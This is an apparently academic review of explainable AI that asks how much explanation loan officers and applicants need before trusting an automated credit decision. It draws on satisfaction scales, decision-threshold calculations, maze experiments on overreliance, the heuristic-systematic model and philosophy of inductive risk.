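# How much explanation people need before they trust an automated system

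## What it means for an explanation to be enough

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research into giving people reasons for what automated systems do. Programmers were already building explanations into the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. Machine learning made the need more pressing. A bank manager can follow a simple statistical model and defend it to a regulator, but nobody can read the reason for a refused loan off a large neural network. Researchers in the field also study how much explanation people need before they trust a system. People differ in this, and some accept a one-line reason while others still feel uninformed after a full account.

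Consider a man who asks a bank for a home loan of $71,000 over 480 months. He earns $3,069 a month, he is unmarried, his credit history is good, the application has no second earner on it, and the property is in a city. The bank's system recommends refusal. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, and if the officer does, the applicant has to decide whether to accept the refusal. The applicant's particulars come from Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), who, in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, trained a model on a public data set of home loan decisions and showed its refusals to survey participants. In their version the system decides alone. The officer comes from the sample letters in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), where a tool only flags risky applications for the bank's staff. (The FCA, or Financial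 Conduct Authority, regulates finance in the UK.)

Schoeffer and colleagues also worked out what would have changed the model's answer. The man would have got his loan with $800 a month from a co-applicant, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in the countryside. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. If he only wants to get a loan next month, it may be enough, since he can ask for a shorter term. If he suspects that the bank marked him down for being unmarried, it is close to useless. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) give the example of an applicant who learns that a higher income would have made them creditworthy, which doesn't rule out that skin colour counted too. The officer may take the same counterfactual as a warning, because a shorter term means higher monthly payments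 on the same income, and an experienced lender might ask why that would lead the model to approve the loan.

Whether an explanation is enough depends on whether the person wants to follow the advice, understand it, act differently next time, or challenge it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", which depends on what the person needs, already knows and wants to achieve. They list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "How does it work?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?", and an answer to one may not answer another.

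The literature uses these terms loosely, so this section defines them. An *explanation* is information a person receives about why a system produced a particular output or how it works in general. The *decision-maker* is the person who must accept, change or reject the system's recommendation, such as a bank officer. The *decision subject* is the person whom the decision is about, such as an applicant. *Perceived sufficiency* is either person's judgement that an explanation has given them enough for their purpose. *Actual sufficiency* is whether the explanation lets them do what they need to do, such as spot an error or challenge the decision. An applicant who is satisfied with the bank's letter, but has missed that the bank's file contains somebody else's unpaid debt, has perceived sufficiency without actual sufficiency.

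### One decision or the whole system

Researchers call an explanation of a single output *local* and an explanation of how the system works across all cases *global*. Mueller and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish between the two, and the loan case shows how easily a reader can confuse them.

One of the explanations in Schoeffer and colleagues' study ranks the factors, from credit history at the top to gender at the bottom. The man whom the bank has just refused has a good credit history, but he will naturally take the top factor as the reason. The researchers computed the ranking by permutation importance, which shuffles one factor's values across many applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The ranking therefore accurately describes what the model depends on across a whole data set, but it gives no reason for this refusal, although its wording (factors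 are "of different importance in the decision") suggests that it does. The three counterfactuals are local, meaning that they hold for this applicant and another would need a different set.

The officer has more use for global information, such as how often the model is right, because they may handle hundreds of these recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues report an accuracy of about 80 percent, but 69 percent of applicants in their data got the loan, so approving everybody would already match 69 percent of the outcomes. Those outcomes are also past lending decisions, with no record of who repaid. An officer who knows only that the model is "80 percent accurate" could easily overestimate it.

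The applicant sometimes needs a global explanation too. If he complains that the bank's procedure is unfair to unmarried people in general, an explanation of his own case won't show whether he is right.

### Asking people whether they have heard enough

The usual way to measure perceived sufficiency is to ask. Hoffman and colleagues built the best-developed instrument among those considered here, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they keep it apart from what they call goodness, which independent researchers can assess with a checklist before any user has touched the system. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a revised version of the paper, adds a word to the definition: users feel that they "sufficiently understand". Its scale has seven statements, and the user marks agreement with each from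 1 to 5:

- From the explanation, the user knows how the tool works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells the user how to use the tool.
- It is useful to the user's goals.
- It shows how accurate the tool is.

The evidence for the scale is thinner than its popularity suggests. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting to mark nine candidate statements as essential, useful or unnecessary. The participants were software engineers, computer scientists, a few psychologists and a test pilot, and none took part as a loan applicant. The statements were internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items of a scale rise and fall together, was 0.86). It is much less certain that the scale can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of such things as cruise control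 and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. The bad explanations were also sparse, contained irrelevant details and were wrong in places, all at once, so the test can't show that readers would mark down an explanation that is fluent, detailed and false, which is the kind an applicant most needs to catch.

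The statements also fit the loan case poorly, because most of them concern how the tool *works*, which is the global question. An applicant could honestly agree with every one of them and still have no idea why the bank refused him.

Schoeffer and colleagues use an item that fits his position better. Their participants rated, again from 1 to 5, whether they had "received sufficient information to judge" the fairness of the decision-making procedures. Unlike the phrase "sufficient detail", this item specifies what the information is for. But the researchers averaged it with four others, such as whether the explanations were thorough and whether they were reasonable, into a single score for "informational fairness", so readers can't recover the answers to this item from the results. In their pilot with 58 people, that score correlated at 0.72 with the score for trustworthiness, perhaps because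 people who feel informed come to trust the system, or because people who like the system rate everything high.

When people rate how complete an explanation seems, their ratings may reflect a good deal of general approval or disapproval. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios for completeness, consistency, fairness, trust and several other qualities, and most of the ratings were strongly correlated.

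Questionnaire items about satisfaction record whether people feel they still don't understand, which no outside observer can report for them. They do not record whether people have understood, and *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". To find out whether an explanation was actually enough, the researcher has to give people a task.

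Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) measured both actual and perceived sufficiency in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as credit applicants, gave them one of four styles of explanation, and had them accept or challenge five decisions, three of which were wrong. In one, the lender's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm considered only debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The measure of actual sufficiency was the number of decisions a participant judged correctly, and a separate question asked whether the information had been sufficient. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's logic were more likely to call the information sufficient (74 to 78 percent, against 62 percent)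 but judged the decisions somewhat less accurately.

A task also has weaknesses, because someone has to decide the right answer. Participants could check only the data error for themselves. The other two refusals counted as wrong because they disagreed with the researchers' own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. A participant who thought a debt-collection account was reason enough to refuse a rich applicant scored zero, though some lenders would presumably have agreed.

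### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude that they can depend on a system when the result could affect them. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following a system's output, whatever the person's attitude to it. *Overreliance* is following the output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right, *under-reliance*.

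The officer in the loan case could rely on the system without trusting it, or the reverse. An officer with forty files on the desk may follow a system they distrust because checking each file would take all week. Another may think highly of the system and still overrule it on a particular application. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) list workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task as factors besides trust that affect reliance. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

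Scharowski and colleagues conclude that each needs its own measure. Trust is an attitude, so one asks about it. They point to a 12-item questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, and *Measures for explainable AI* offers a shorter one with eight statements, such as "I am wary of the [tool]". Reliance is behaviour, so one watches. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, for which people make an estimate, see the system's estimate, and then give a final one:

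weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer first estimates the applicant's risk of default at 10 percent, the system estimates 30 percent, and the officer settles on 25 percent. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if the officer had ignored the system and 1 if the officer had adopted its estimate.

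Findings on whether explanations raise trust are hard to interpret because researchers use the word for different measures. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to sort genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and found that certain explanations increased "trust", measured as the share of cases in which people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues, working on university admissions, measured "trust" with a questionnaire and found that explanations left it unchanged. These results may not conflict. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such experiments, finds several in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour.

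Neither measure shows whether the person was right to follow the system's advice. A weight of advice of 0.75 is good only if the applicant really is a bad risk. To detect overreliance, researchers must include cases in which the system is wrong and count how often people still follow it. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measure reliance in this way and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so there is little direct evidence about people like the loan officer, who do the job every day. The studies' standard matches a principle in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) likewise treats satisfaction, comprehension and the joint performance of human and machine as separate levels of evaluation, and relays an argument that neither satisfaction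 nor comprehension predicts joint performance.

Most of this apparatus is designed for the officer. The applicant receives no advice to weigh. For him, relying on the system means accepting the refusal, and overreliance means accepting one that he should have challenged, which is roughly what Belton and colleagues tested. Their participants had a small payment for correct answers at stake, but no loan. This limits what the study can show about trust, because people answering a survey about an imaginary credit card are not very vulnerable, and the definition that Scharowski and colleagues take from Lee and See requires a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability".

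### How much is enough

Even people who accept all these definitions can disagree about how much explanation is enough. A common assumption is that more is better, since each piece of information gives the officer and the applicant more to go on. Others hold that a moderate amount is best. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec for the claim that too much and too little transparency can both do harm, and in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* the most satisfying explanations were mostly those that people rated as neither too simple nor too complex. A third view is that an officer can rely on a system that has proved right over thousands of loans without knowing how it works, much as passengers board an aeroplane. There may also be no amount that is right in general, because people differ in how confident they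 want to be before they stop asking (their sufficiency threshold). *Measures for explainable AI* describes some users who take a computer's claims as true because they come from a computer, and others who want reasons to believe them.

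## How a person decides that they have heard enough

Social psychologists were studying when people stop weighing a message and make up their minds well before anyone asked this about automated decisions. One of their main theories is the heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken developed from 1980 onwards to explain persuasion. In this model, people can judge a message in two ways. *Systematic processing* means thinking carefully about all the available information. *Heuristic processing* means applying a quick rule, such as "experts know best", to something easy to notice, like the speaker's credentials. For example, loan officers process systematically when they check each stated reason against the applicant's file, and heuristically when they sign because they think the bank's system is usually right.

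### The gap between actual and desired confidence

Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* uses two principles to explain how much effort people put into a judgment. Under the least-effort principle, people prefer the easier way of judging if all else is equal. Under the sufficiency principle, they will work harder to reach the confidence they want, their sufficiency threshold. Their effort therefore depends on the gap between the confidence they have and the confidence they want. People try quick rules first. If a gap remains, and they have the time and knowledge to read carefully, they do so until it closes.

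Suppose an officer is 75 percent sure that the system's recommendation is right and wants to be 80 percent sure. The system's good reputation may be enough to make up the difference. A second officer, who is also 75 percent sure but wants to be 95 percent sure, will probably have to read the explanation. So will a third, who wants to be only 80 percent sure but starts at 40. The second and third officers look the same to a colleague because both keep asking for reasons, but only the second has a high threshold.

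The first experiment on the model tested the effect of wanting to be right. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for a change, such as switching from semesters to trimesters. He gave either two arguments or six, and had earlier either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session changed their opinions more when he gave six arguments, and the praise or insult made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed by the praise or insult but not by the number of arguments.

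In 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken tested both sides of the gap between the confidence people want and the confidence they have. Their readers learned what other people thought, then read a message that agreed or disagreed with that consensus. Readers who believed their task was important, which should raise the confidence they want, processed the message carefully whether or not it agreed with the consensus. Readers who thought the task unimportant processed it carefully only when it disagreed, and otherwise relied mostly on the consensus. Disagreement presumably lowers the confidence people already have, so it opens a gap even when they want little confidence.

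If loan officers behave the same way, an officer may accept a one-line reason for a refusal they expected but go through the whole file when the system refuses someone who looked like a safe borrower. Accepting the short reason in the first case doesn't mean that the officer generally needs little explanation.

But surprise doesn't always make people read more. Petty, Fleming and colleagues point to research in which people processed a message less when the speaker took an unexpected position. This may still fit the sufficiency principle, because a speaker who argues against their own apparent interest can seem more believable, which would narrow the gap.

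The model as described so far also assumes that the reader wants an accurate answer. Chaiken and Ledgerwood recognise other motives, including the wish to defend a conclusion one already prefers. A refused applicant would obviously prefer to conclude that the bank is wrong. He may read the letter closely but selectively, so careful reading alone doesn't show that he is weighing the reasons fairly.

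### Stopping at the first good answer

Economics has an older idea with a similar structure. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the boundary at an *aspiration level*, then look at the alternatives one by one and take the first satisfactory one. Economists call this *satisficing*. Simon was objecting to theories in which a person works out the value of every alternative and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complicated.

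Simon's main example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The obvious objection is that a rule that treats both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory ignores his preference for the larger sum. Simon replies that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before he sees the next.

An applicant who wonders why the bank refused him may stop looking for reasons once he has a plausible one, even if it is incomplete or wrong. If the explanation is "Your income is too low for this loan," he may accept it and never look for mistakes in his file.

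Simon also suggests that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, although a persistent person may widen the search instead. If this holds for explanations, an applicant who has written to the bank three times and received only stock replies may eventually settle for a reason he would have rejected at first, and feel sufficiently informed without having learned anything.

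Whether satisficing is a sensible way to decide depends on what the person knows. Simon shows that a seller who knew the probability of every future offer could calculate the lowest price worth accepting each day, which equals what he could expect to get by waiting. Most sellers don't know these probabilities, so they start high and adjust. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, concludes that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can do better than complicated methods where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. A loan officer with records of thousands of past loans has at least rough probabilities, so it is worth calculating how much explanation would be enough for that officer.

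### When advice is good enough to follow

Suppose that the bank's system recommends *approving* a loan to a new applicant. The officer believes with probability p that the advice is right, meaning that the applicant would repay. Let G be the gain from following right advice and L the loss from following wrong advice, and let rejecting the advice be worth 0. On average, following it is then worth

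pG − (1 − p)L

and this is at least 0 when

p ≥ L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the lowest confidence at which following the advice is no worse than rejecting it. Take a loan secured on a house, where a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4 because the bank recovers much of its money from the sale. The threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If the loan is unsecured and a default costs 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

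The officer starts at p = 0.70, below both thresholds, and reads the explanation. It consists of separate pieces that the officer can check, such as a statement that the applicant has had the same job for six years. Suppose a piece is present and survives the check 80 percent of the time when the advice is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, each surviving piece multiplies the odds that the advice is right by 80/40, or 2. The odds start at 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. One surviving piece raises them to 4.67, a probability of 0.82. Three pieces give 0.949, just short of the higher threshold, and four give 0.974. The officer therefore needs one surviving piece to justify approving the secured loan and four to justify approving the unsecured loan.

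This works only if the pieces are independent. If all four come from one credit file, and that file belongs to someone else with the same name, all four are wrong, and an officer who doubles the odds four times will be far too confident. A piece that would pass the check equally often whether the advice was right or wrong leaves the odds unchanged, though the officer may still feel surer after reading it.

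### What reading costs

Checking a piece takes time, so the officer also has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Suppose that L is 4 and only one piece is available. An officer at 0.70 who doesn't read it should reject the advice, for a payoff of 0. An officer who does read it will approve the loan only if the piece survives. They gain 1 with probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 and lose 4 with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so checking is worth 0.56 − 0.48 = 0.08. If the effort of checking outweighs that gain, the officer should stop and reject the advice, even though the piece might have taken them past the threshold.

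Doctors face the same decision when they consider ordering a test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For an officer with one piece available, an effort penalty of 0.06 and L at 4, the thresholds are about 0.69 and 0.90. Below 0.69, a single piece is too unlikely to make the officer accept the advice, and above 0.90 it is too unlikely to make the officer reject it.

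The calculation differs here from the sufficiency principle, under which people stop once they reach the confidence they want. An officer who has checked one piece and reached a confidence of 0.82 is past the threshold of 0.80 and should approve the loan if they have to decide immediately. But if there is one more piece, checking it is worth about 0.26, over three times what the first was worth on its own, because the decision is still close and a failed check would reverse it. Someone who stops as soon as the advice is worth following will often stop too early.

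High stakes can also lead to less reading. Suppose there are plenty of pieces and each costs 0.10 to check. With L at 4, the officer can plan to check up to two pieces and approve the loan only if both survive. This plan is worth 0.448 − 0.192 = 0.256 before checking costs. The officer stops if the first piece fails, so they check 1.68 pieces on average and come out about 0.09 ahead. With L at 19, the officer needs at least four surviving pieces. Approving after four is worth only 0.287 − 0.146 = 0.141, while checking costs 0.255 on average. No other plan breaks even, so the officer does best to reject the advice unread. An observer could mistake this for indifference to the explanation, but the officer wants to check more of it than is worthwhile.

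### Why two people stop at different points

According to the calculation, people can differ in several ways even if they all reason perfectly. The table shows how many pieces have to survive before the advice is worth following, ignoring the effort of reading.

| Officer | Pieces needed if L = 4 | Pieces needed if L = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.70, each piece doubles the odds | 1 | 4 |
| Starts at 0.90, each piece doubles the odds | 0 | 2 |
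| Starts at 0.50, each piece doubles the odds | 2 | 5 |
| Starts at 0.70, each piece multiplies the odds by 1.2 | 3 | 12 |

*Starting confidence* covers whatever the person believes before reading, for example because the system has been right before.

The *stakes* are the gains and losses as the person sees them, so an officer and an applicant can have different thresholds for the same decision. An applicant who accepts a correct refusal saves the few hours it takes to complain, but if the refusal is wrong, he may lose a house by accepting it. His possible loss (L) is then many times his possible gain (G), so he may reasonably want far more explanation than the officer.

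The size of the stakes matters as well as their ratio. If G and L are both ten times as large, the threshold stays at 0.80, but checking the single piece is worth 0.8 instead of 0.08. People will then put more effort into reaching the same confidence.

*Effort cost* is lower for somebody who reads credit files every day or who enjoys working through them.

Finally, people can differ in how *diagnostic* they think a piece is, meaning how strongly it separates right advice from wrong. The officer in the last row thinks a surviving piece is only slightly more likely when the advice is right, and so needs twelve pieces where a colleague needs four. An experiment by Darke and colleagues, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, suggests that people consider this mainly when the outcome affects them. Students learned that, in a poll of either ten or a thousand fellow students, 80 percent had supported,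 or opposed, a plan for comprehensive exams. Students who expected to sit the exams were more persuaded by the larger poll, while those who would have graduated by then were persuaded regardless of the poll's size.

These quantities can also affect one another. In a study by Chaiken and Maheswaran, people read about a new answering machine in a text that came either from the magazine *Consumer Reports* or from a shop's promotional pamphlet. When the text mixed strong and weak arguments, even people with good reason to read carefully thought better of the machine if the text came from the magazine. Similarly, an officer at the bank who already trusts the system may count a vague reason as evidence for its advice, while a distrustful colleague may count the same reason against it.

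A person's habits and personality may shift any of these quantities. We can't tell which one from the number of questions they ask, because an officer who wants four pieces of explanation may face high stakes or have a low opinion of the system or the explanation.

### Testing the effort term with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh effort in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. The researchers suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to read them.

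In five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

The first study varied the size of the maze. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In large ones (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25) but didn't find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough, but they hadn't said in advance how hard a maze would have to be, so the study only partly supports the theory.

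In the second study, the explanation was harder to use. Participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze and had to follow it square by square. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, so this is the most direct evidence that effort matters. It also shows that a complete explanation can fail to reduce overreliance if it is tedious to check.

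In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI when it was wrong. The change made checking easier but also drew attention to the error, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from saved effort.

A further study varied the payment for a correct answer between 1 cent and 50 cents. People overrelied on the AI less when the payment was 50 cents. The larger payment raises the stakes without changing the ratio of gain to loss, so in the calculation above the threshold would stay the same and the effort would be more worthwhile. The last study measured how much people would give up to save effort. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer, and the computer adjusted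 the lower offer after each choice. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth about two cents, for the highlighted path than for the written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the effect of explanations in large mazes to depend on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, but they found no such interaction. A later, unplanned analysis suggested one in medium mazes. Perhaps nearly everyone finds a large maze too laborious, as the researchers propose, but establishing this would take a new experiment.

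These results may not apply well to a bank. A maze has one right exit, so a person can check the AI's answer by tracing the path. But however easy it is to read a list of the factors behind a credit decision, a loan officer can confirm every factor and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that most explanations in real use are incomplete in this way, and that solving mazes for small payments is a low-stakes task.

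### Whether stakes change what one is justified in believing

In the calculation, the stakes change the threshold but not p. An officer whose p is 0.82 should approve the secured loan and not the unsecured one, even though the evidence that the applicant will repay is equally good in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether one can always separate evidence from stakes in this way.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. One should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the problem of *inductive risk*. It also arises for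 a bank's automated loan system, because someone had to choose how high the estimated risk of default must be before the system recommends refusal. That choice reflects what mistakes cost the bank, and may not take into account how they affect the applicant.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.82 has accepted that 0.82 is the right figure. The objection has some force for credit models, since people choose the data and decide when the model is accurate enough to use. But reporting a probability can still be useful. An officer who learns that the estimated risk of default is 18 percent can apply their own threshold, which they can't do if they see only the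 word "refuse".

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath apply a similar thought to ordinary belief in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). A traveller in Boston hears from a stranger that the train makes all the small stops on the way to Providence. The stops hardly matter to him, and he seems justified in believing the stranger. Another traveller overhears the same thing, but her career depends on getting to one of those stops in time. She ought to ask a guard. Fantl and McGrath conclude that she isn't yet justified in believing the stranger, although her evidence is as good as his. They rely on the principle that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Philosophers use the term *pragmatic encroachment* for the view that practical matters affect what a person may believe or can know.

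Those who think knowledge doesn't depend on the stakes reject this principle. They agree that the second traveller should ask a guard, but explain this entirely by what she stands to lose. Jessica Brown (2008) gives the example of a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows which kidney to remove, but should still check the notes before she operates. If the example works, a person can know something and still be obliged to check it. A defender of encroachment can answer that the surgeon doesn't really know until she has looked.

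When an officer and an applicant disagree about whether an explanation is enough, both views lead to much the same advice, which is that the person with more to lose should ask for more before acting. The views differ over whether an explanation can justify a belief for everyone who reads it. If stakes affect only action, the officer and the applicant can agree that the letter makes it 82 percent likely that the refusal was correct, and disagree only about whether the applicant should accept the refusal. If Fantl and McGrath are right, the same letter may justify the officer in believing that the refusal was correct but not justify the applicant in believing it. Keeping evidence and stakes apart is more useful in practice, because the two can then find out whether they disagree about the facts or only have different things to lose.

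## Does more explanation earn more trust?

If people stop asking for reasons once they are as confident as they want to be, a longer explanation should bring more of them to that point, but it is less clear that it should make them trust the system. Some researchers think fuller explanations earn more trust because people who get them feel fairly treated and understand the system better. Others think trust peaks at a moderate amount of explanation, because people explain things to each other selectively and extra detail takes effort to read.

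### The case for fuller explanation

Workplace psychologists find that employees care about the outcome of a decision, how the employer reached it, and whether anyone explained it to them adequately. The adequacy of the explanation is called "informational fairness". An employee who misses a promotion may accept the result if her manager explains the choice properly, and resent it if he doesn't. If people judge automated systems in the same way, a bank that explains its automated decisions more fully will seem fairer, and therefore more trustworthy, even to the people it refuses.

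*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022) tested this on 397 people from an online panel, using the same home loan data as in its pilot. Each participant read about two applicants the lender had refused, then rated informational fairness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four amounts of information, each including everything in the one before.

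| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors, with the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

(The last column comes from an open question about what was missing. The researchers counted people who left it blank as satisfied, so it probably understates how many wanted more.)

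Ratings of informational fairness and trustworthiness both rose at every step, but informational fairness rose about twice as much. The increase in trustworthiness was statistically significant only over two or more steps. The bare list of factors helped least. People who got it wanted to know why the system used these factors and not others, and whether a factor such as being married counted for or against an applicant.

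In the researchers' statistical model, more information made people feel better informed (a coefficient of 0.37), and people who felt better informed rated the system as more trustworthy (0.78). The product of the two is an indirect effect of 0.29. The direct effect of information was slightly negative, at −0.09, so the total was 0.20. Among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more information trusted the system a little less. Participants' comments suggest this was because the explanations disclosed that the system considered gender, which many thought irrelevant or wrong, although some felt better when they saw that gender came last in the ranking.

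This is good evidence that the amount of information affects both ratings, because the researchers assigned that amount at random. They could not randomly assign the feeling of being informed, so the evidence that this feeling raises trust is weaker. As in the pilot, the link may only reflect a general liking for the system. The first step in the table is also hard to interpret, because people who saw only the refusal did not learn that a computer had made the decision, while everyone else did.

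Another argument for fuller explanation is that people need it to form an accurate *mental model*, their picture of how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two qualities of an explanation. It is *sound* to the extent that what it includes is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. A letter that correctly names three of a bank's eleven factors is sound but incomplete. A letter that covers all eleven, but describes a complicated calculation as a simple points score, is complete but not fully sound.

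The researchers tried four combinations of soundness and completeness on 17 people, who listened to songs from a music recommender and said why they thought it had chosen each one. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes, then used the votes of 100 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) on each song. The soundest explanation showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. To vary completeness, the researchers showed more or fewer of the similar listeners and included or left out a flow chart of the whole process.

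The group that got the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four most accurate mental models. Most people who got the medium version, which the researchers had expected to work best, had some of the least accurate. People with complete explanations also thought the effort was more worthwhile, even when the explanations weren't very sound. But people who got complete and unsound explanations trusted them least. One of them was repeatedly shown loudness as the reason and couldn't understand why the system ignored everything else.

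With four or five people in each group, the results are suggestive at best. Kulesza and colleagues also measured trust in the *explanations* (whether people thought them accurate and complete), and someone can believe an explanation and distrust the system because of it. Still, the study gives some support to complete explanations, because every participant at some point credited the recommender with information it didn't have, such as the lyrics or the singer's tone of voice. People fill gaps in an explanation with guesses, and a refused applicant who sees only part of the bank's list may well guess that the rest includes his race or religion.

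### The case for a moderate amount

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, made the main theoretical argument for saying less in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about everyday explanation. People rarely give all the causes of an event, or expect to hear them. They select one or two, typically whatever was unusual or whatever explains why this event happened instead of the one the listener expected. Asked why a house burned down, people mention the faulty wiring and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. In the same way, a friend who worked at the bank would tell the man with the home loan that the term was too long, rather than take him through eleven factors.

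Explaining something by selecting a cause works well between friends because the speaker knows what puzzles the listener and can answer a follow-up question. A bank's letter has neither advantage. The bank may also have an interest in which cause it selects, so someone who suspects discrimination has good reason not to let the bank choose.

The main experimental evidence for a moderate amount of explanation comes from an online course, described in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). Kizilcec got the idea for the experiment from a large university class in which students discovered that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor published the original grades beside the corrected ones.

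In the experiment, learners on the teaching platform Coursera submitted an essay, graded it themselves, and graded several essays by classmates. An algorithm combined each learner's peer grades and corrected them for graders who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. Each learner then saw the final grade with one of three messages, which Kizilcec assigned at random:

- The low-transparency message gave the grade and described it simply as the grade from the learner's peers, which was not quite true, since the algorithm had adjusted it.
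- The medium message explained that the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy in grading, and named the statistical procedure.
- The high-transparency message added the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

On the same page, learners answered four questions: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec measured trust as the average of the four answers, on a scale from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they got.

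| Message | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect on trust across all learners. It mattered only when learners were disappointed. Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did after a low- or high-transparency message, but the two groups trusted it about equally after the medium one. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored disappointed learners' trust, and that adding information about the outcome undid this. This fits Maheswaran and Chaiken's experiments, in which even unmotivated readers processed a message carefully when it was unexpected.

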